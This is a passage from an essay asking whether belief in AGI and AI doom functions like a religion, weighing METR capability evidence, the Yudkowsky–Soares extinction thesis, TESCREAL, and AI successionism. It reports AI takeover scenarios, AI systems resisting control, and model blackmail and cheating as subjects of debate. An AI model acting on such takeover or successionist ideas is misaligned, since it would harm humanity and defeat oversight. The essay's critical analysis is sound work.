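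Briggs later narrowed his argument again. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but he allowed that people from a culture full of messiahs might use messianic language to express a hope or fear about something real. He did not think anyone should be complacent about AI. By then he was objecting only to the messianic description of the future, so a person could agree with him and still expect AGI soon.

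### Is it suspicious to live at an important time?

The essayist Freddie deBoer offered an argument that doesn't rely on prophecies. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his 2024 reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, deBoer supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years and that a lucky person lives for 100. He calculates that such a life covers 0.33% of human history, so it would be a strange coincidence if it included the most important part. Alexander points out that the correct figure is 0.033%, which would make the coincidence ten times less likely.

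Alexander objects that deBoer's calculation treats every century as equally likely to contain the great event. That assumption works for asteroid strikes, but the greatest playwright is more likely to be born when more people are alive, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. New technologies depend on earlier ones, so for them he measures time by economic and technical progress instead of years. DeBoer's lifetime also includes the 1983 false alarm that may have brought the world closest to nuclear war, which would look like an absurd coincidence if that event had been equally likely to happen at any time in the past 300,000 years.

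He estimates a chance of about 15% that the most exciting advance in history so far falls within a lifetime like deBoer's. He doubles this to roughly 30% for a singularity as large as the change brought by farming or industry, because changes of that size have happened twice. He guesses about 7% for an apocalypse but says he is unsure.

The objection to treating all centuries as equal is sound, but the 30% is very uncertain. Alexander's own measures of how much progress deBoer has lived through range from 15% to 66%, depending on whether he counts output or productivity, and absolute or proportional growth. A critic could start another dispute over which to use. Alexander doesn't rely on the number much, though, and calls such starting probabilities "easy-come, easy-go." For example, the chance of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from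 the window should disregard that figure.

DeBoer had another argument, which the arithmetic does not address. People have an obvious motive to think their own times are important, because it makes them important too. Their feeling that everything is about to change should therefore not persuade anyone, any more than the zeal of the failed prophets should.

### What the forecasters have now

One of Briggs's commenters asked what we should think if a man announcing a god could show that prayers to it already worked, earned companies billions and worked better every year. AI researchers can show this kind of evidence for their systems, which no failed prophet could do.

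The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

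The measure has known faults. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the time people needed.

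How well the results carry over to ordinary work is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from such benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google found in their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff also asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the tests useful.

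METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. On one reading of the report, that research is now moving about twice as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR on the point that matters most to anyone expecting an intelligence explosion.

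Even if we discount these observations heavily, they still count as evidence because they could have been disappointing. If the models had stopped improving in 2023, METR's tests would have shown it. Evidence of this kind raised the probability in the invented example from 1% to 17%, and the real figure may be far higher.

Neither paradise nor extinction by AI can happen without very capable AI, so progress in AI capability makes both more likely than they were. It does not show that either will happen. Even the step from capable AI to an intelligence explosion needs its own evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then feed on itself until it produces superintelligence. Researchers still need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage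 could slow them down however capable AI becomes.

### Can anyone test the prediction of doom?

Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology." Ten years later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended his talk and quoted the line without "given our current technology." The omitted words matter because researchers now have capable systems to experiment on. A newer form of the complaint is that the people predicting doom don't experiment on these systems.

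*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) compares *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, to religion. The book argues that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone in pursuit of those preferences. Barnett and colleagues think the book is wrong, and they also call its method "more theology than science" because it reasons at length about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, explains itself through parables and makes no predictions that anyone could check on today's systems.

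The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, so they can hardly think powerful AI is a fantasy. They accept the forecast of powerful AI, which METR's results support, but reject the forecast of doom.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They conclude that developers should get something much closer to what they train for. They also find the book's examples of alien behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, depressingly human.

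When somebody reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that these examples were weak evidence but still evidence, since a machine that drives people to suicide seems alien enough. Another pointed out that dangerous human-like motives would be a different worry from the one in the book. That worry might be no less serious, because a very powerful machine with ordinary human vices would also be alarming. Much of the thread was about whether Mechanize's founders or Yudkowsky had the larger financial stake in their opinions, which doesn't help decide who is right.

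A better reply, common on LessWrong, is that an observation can help decide between two theories only if they predict different things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to behave well while they are weak, because developers train them to, and their critics expect the same because they think the training works. Years of polite chatbots are therefore not evidence for either side, for the same reason that a prophet's sincerity did not change the 1% estimate. But if nothing that happens before the disaster can count against the theory, very little can count for it, and its defenders have to rely on the argument alone.

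Barnett and colleagues would rather rely on practical experience. Cars and aeroplanes became safer as engineers found faults and fixed them, and they say AI models have become more controllable in the same way. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, with time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fixes will have to work the first time they are tried on a machine that could kill everyone if they failed. Success with weaker machines is some evidence that the fixes would work, but how strong that evidence is depends on how similar the machines are, which is what the two sides dispute.

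Reasoning about a catastrophe that nobody can safely test is not necessarily theology. Cegłowski opened his talk with the example of physicists who calculated, before the first atomic explosion, whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained network will have when it is much more capable, so neither side can do that calculation. Yudkowsky's early preference for weak, vague predictions suits this situation better than the unqualified prediction in his book's title.

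## Does the belief work like a religion, and does it do harm?

When AP (2025) asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes. He explained that his expectations about the future affect what he does and how he feels about being here. Many people could say the same about medicine or politics, so a sense of purpose isn't enough to make a religion. To test the claim that belief in AGI works like a religion, we need a definition that some groups would fail to meet.

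Stef Aupers, a sociologist at Leuven University, did four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley about twenty-five years ago and interviewed around forty people in computing. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026), he recalls a programmer who announced "I will become a god!" and others who found software so unpredictable that it seemed to have a spirit. Aupers concedes that this reverence for machines lacks the long tradition, institutions and doctrines that scholars usually expect of a religion, but he answers that their categories may be out of date. He may be right, but if scholars can loosen the definition whenever a case doesn't fit, nothing could disprove the claim that this reverence is a religion.

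A stricter definition of religion would require a shared doctrine, a community, an aim that members hold sacred, and a refusal to let evidence change their minds. Effective altruists and rationalists clearly have a community, but they may not hold anything sacred in the sense of refusing to weigh it against other goods. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan notes in Asterisk that large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and people in the far future. Some people who work on preventing pandemics also donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

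Some of the believers have changed their minds. Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up superintelligence, then turned against it after concluding that nobody knew how to control it. He has since put the chance of doom at 99.5%, according to Samuel's essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), so he may have exchanged one near-certainty for another, as converts sometimes do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, is a better example because he expressed more doubt than people usually do about an article of faith. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away, shortened his estimate, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely. He put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

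### One faith or several?

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the supposed shared doctrine TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (a 1990s movement whose members discussed mind uploading and life on other planets), singularitarianism (the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about), cosmism (which looks forward to humans merging with technology), rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs are driving the race to build AGI and that the prejudices of eugenics run through them. The transhumanist Julian Huxley, for example, was also a eugenicist.

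Torres argued in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that TESCREAL works like a religion. It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens," with frozen bodies replacing the resurrection. Torres described the dispute between people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it as a "clash of eschatologies" within one secular religion. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compared the two camps to quarrelling denominations.

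Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole." They later left transhumanism too, and now call themself an "ardent apostate." Apostates know a movement from the inside, but they may assume that everyone else joined for the same reasons they did.

Torres points to connections between people to show how far the bundle reaches. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's early money came from backers associated with effective altruism. These connections make it likely that the movements influenced the companies, but they don't show what most of the companies' employees believe. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it.

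In replying to Torres, Brennan concedes that the TESCREAL label is useful for telling outsiders about assumptions that opponents in the AI debate share, which they need to know to follow the argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people would die because of a delay, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will strongly influence it, and that our descendants, whatever they are made of, should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law.

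Brennan denies that people who accept one of the beliefs accept the rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, for example, helped organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. He fears unregulated AI, but he told AP that the scientific case for theories like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

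Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Torres could answer that Catholics and Protestants disagreed violently but were all Christians. But if no disagreement can show that two people belong to different religions, the thesis has the same fault as a definition that scholars can always loosen. A better test would be whether people who hold one of the seven beliefs tend to hold the other six, but neither side offers a survey that would settle this.

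Brennan is not much troubled by the word "religion." Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan says "I'm all for religion" if a community that does so counts as one.

### An accusation or a description

Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, objects to Torres on different grounds in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She accepts the term "secular religion", but she says Torres uses it to expose people as frauds who claim to follow science while secretly doing something else. Scholars of religion, she writes, soon learn that a wish to rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals." She treats the term as a "guidepost" to where people are placing their hopes for a better future.

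She also rejects the argument that AI is tainted by its association with eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future." But eugenics was ordinary science at the time, and statistics grew up alongside it, so the association extends to much of modern science and is no reason to single out AI. This resembles the objection to condemning a belief by its origin, though van Geuns does think the inheritance matters. Galton expected science to take over from religion, and Altman and Andreessen expect machine intelligence to take over from human society in much the same way.

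In her account, the new handover also transfers property. Companies train their models on what humanity has written and drawn, then sell access by subscription. This complaint is equally serious whether or not anyone at the companies has ever hoped for a paradise.

### Who is going all in?

Samuel's 2023 account of the outlook ended with believers betting everything on AGI. The people racing to build it come fairly close to doing that. Tegmark told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies all tell the same story, in which AI is so dangerous that "I have to do it and nobody else."

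That reasoning does not require any hope of salvation. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described it as a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears that the other will, and both end up less safe. Governments have built weapons for this reason without holding religious beliefs about them.

Gilman himself prefers a religious explanation, which he borrows from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin. Voegelin thought that fascists and Marxists were trying to "immanentize the eschaton," or bring about the last judgment in this world by their own efforts. Gilman applies this to both the pessimists and the optimists. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well than it fits an executive who expects his product to end history, because they want nobody to build such a product.

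Soares told Samuel that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk"; they shout at the driver to stop. Yet Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence with human values is possible in principle, and he wants one because it could help people reach another solar system before the sun dies. "There's literally nothing else our species can bet on," he told her, if it is ever to colonise the galaxies. He shares the builders' hope and, in that remark, talks of betting on it. Torres would say that he differs from the accelerationists only about timing, but he isn't staking everything on superintelligence, because he opposes building it until somebody knows how to do so safely.

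### Faith or money?

Geraci, the scholar of religion, told AP that money helps explain why such talk has spread. Twenty years ago the fantasy, "true or not, wasn't really generating a lot of money," he said, but Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is near. Geraci also considers human beings inherently religious, and suspects that AI attracts people in Silicon Valley who have set aside the usual ways of seeking transcendence. Money is still a rival explanation to faith, as it was in Gorcenski's account of executives and regulators.

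Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the financial explanation also covers warnings of extinction, because they advertise how powerful the technology is. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 makes that harder to believe. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*).

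Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe" it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." It is hard to see how a company would profit from its staff saying this.

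Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, and that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company backing. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

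Alexander makes a strong case that the fear is sincere, but he does not answer Geraci, who was talking about the promise that AGI is close. Investors may well reward that promise whatever anyone thinks about extinction. Sincerity also does not rule out a religious explanation. If Amodei held these beliefs before they could make him rich, we would expect that of a convert as well as of someone who noticed a real danger early.

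The public's alarm may also have another cause. Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached 6.1 million. Lichtenberg notes that a majority of Americans had turned against data centres between the two posts. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

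### What harm has it done?

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who now faces thirteen felony charges, including attempted murder. According to Religion News Service, he had written about his fear that AI would cause human extinction and had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

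Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for the attack. Yudkowsky condemned it and said that "only law can prevent extinction." If the charges are true, the case fits Schwarz's warning about the sacred, except that the suspect apparently feared AGI rather than worshipped it. But activists have firebombed laboratories over animal testing, and people who think lives are at stake sometimes turn violent whether or not their cause resembles a religion. One attack, which nearly everyone in the movement denounced, is weak evidence of how the movement usually affects its members.

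Torres finds the danger in the ideas themselves. They ask what would be off limits if the goal were paradise, and cite Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive today. Brennan answers that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments and that Torres has found hardly anyone acting on them. Rationalists talk about "getting off the crazy train," which means rejecting an argument that leads to a monstrous conclusion, because the reasoning is more likely to be wrong than their conscience. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to do this, and that the danger lies in effective altruists' unusual willingness to act on philosophy outside the classroom.

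The most obvious example is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan notes that the movement condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil. But the condemnation shows only what effective altruists approve of, not whether a belief in doing the most good made it easier for Bankman-Fried to excuse what he did.

Torres also criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres wants a moratorium on AI research too, and that somebody would have to enforce it. A government considering either proposal would have to weigh the danger of war against the danger of the technology, as governments have done with other weapons since 1945.

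Duncan accuses the rationalist community of fostering abusive experiments along with its stories of salvation. If so, the community harmed its own believers, which people often associate with cults. But small, intense groups can mistreat their members under almost any doctrine, so a critic would have to show what belief in AGI contributed.

### From doomers to successionists

Samuel returned to the subject in the 2025 essay that quotes Soares. According to its title, the doomers are not making an argument, but in the text she calls many of their arguments "alarmingly compelling." She also found the opposing view compelling, that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt as it did to electricity. She compared considering both views at once to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions,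 values and ways of interpreting evidence support one another.

This is fairer to the doomers than the religious comparison was, because it treats their critics the same way. It also gives less reason to dismiss the doomers. Samuel advises taking each story apart to look for a bad assumption or a hidden value, which again means judging the arguments.

The religious comparison applies much better to the AI successionists Samuel describes in her May 2026 essay for Vox. They believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should replace us, even if we go extinct. Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor." Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked what we should do if AI could carry it further. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI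 company told her that he didn't mind if humans died out, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

Some of these people use religious language about themselves. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel discussed how successionism borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence. The believers in her 2023 essay hoped to live for ever, but the man at the party was content to die out. His attitude is closer to martyrdom, and it is the clearest case so far of somebody valuing AI enough to accept almost any human loss for it.

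Samuel says this is not a fringe view, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the room. But Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

In reply to the successionists, Samuel calls for a new humanism. She thinks the old kind fails because it tries to protect a fixed human nature, when people have always changed themselves. The farming diet reshaped our jaws, for example, and algorithms now direct our attention. She argues that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic viewpoint from which humans could be worth less than machines. A successionist would probably answer that things could have value to a conscious AI too.

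Torres thinks that Samuel has picked out too small a group. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres expects the same outcome, because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary people around using up resources. Brennan objects to calling such people pro-extinction. They say Yudkowsky is among the most "anti-death people" they have met, and that an upload with Brennan's memories and personality might be Brennan. That depends on what makes someone the same person, an old and unsolved problem. Torres's worry about people who decline to be uploaded applies either way, and anyone who promises that both kinds of people could live side by side should answer it.

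### When rationalists do the debunking

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains why AI successionism spreads, and says at the outset that he will leave aside whether it is true. Rationalists usually object when critics explain rationalist beliefs this way instead of answering them.

Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They can resolve the conflict by deciding that the risk is small, that it is better for careful people to build the technology first, or that replacing humanity would be good, which lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Ideas that support this last answer are easy to find: contempt for human cruelty, sympathy for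 machines that might be conscious, Moravec's description of robots as our "mind children," and the belief that progress is inevitable. Kulveit's example of the belief in inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, who also compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology.

Samuel's readers might use this kind of argument against belief in AGI, but Kulveit applies it to successionists near the AI industry. He is careful to state separately that he thinks successionism is false and dangerous. He also adds an appendix of direct objections, including that most people want their children to inherit the future and never agreed to anything else.

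A commenter on the post objected that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same post about "AI safety." Kulveit partly agreed. He said he had overlapping concerns about the spread of belief in doom, but his notes on it were far from a draft, and others had already covered the subject well for LessWrong's readers.

The commenter's version would be fairly easy to write. Kulveit tells readers to be suspicious of any answer that makes them the hero, and people trying to save the world from AI are also the heroes of their own story. His theory fits them less well in one respect, because it predicts comforting beliefs and expecting extinction is not very comforting. But that belief can still give people importance, friends and a job.

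Not all rationalists oppose handing the future to AI. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes an essay in which Alexander says that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. This is far from wanting humans to die out, and it depends on a very large assumption about what the AI would be like. But it is about as close to "thy will be done" as a secular writer is likely to come, and Kulveit's questions about the appeal of such ideas also apply to it.

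Rationalists who discount agreement among successionists would, to be consistent, have to discount agreement among doomers for the same reasons. Alexander fairly cites his survey of worried researchers to show that the worry is not a corporate plot. But anyone who cited it as evidence that AI will kill us would first have to ask what else could have made so many researchers worry.
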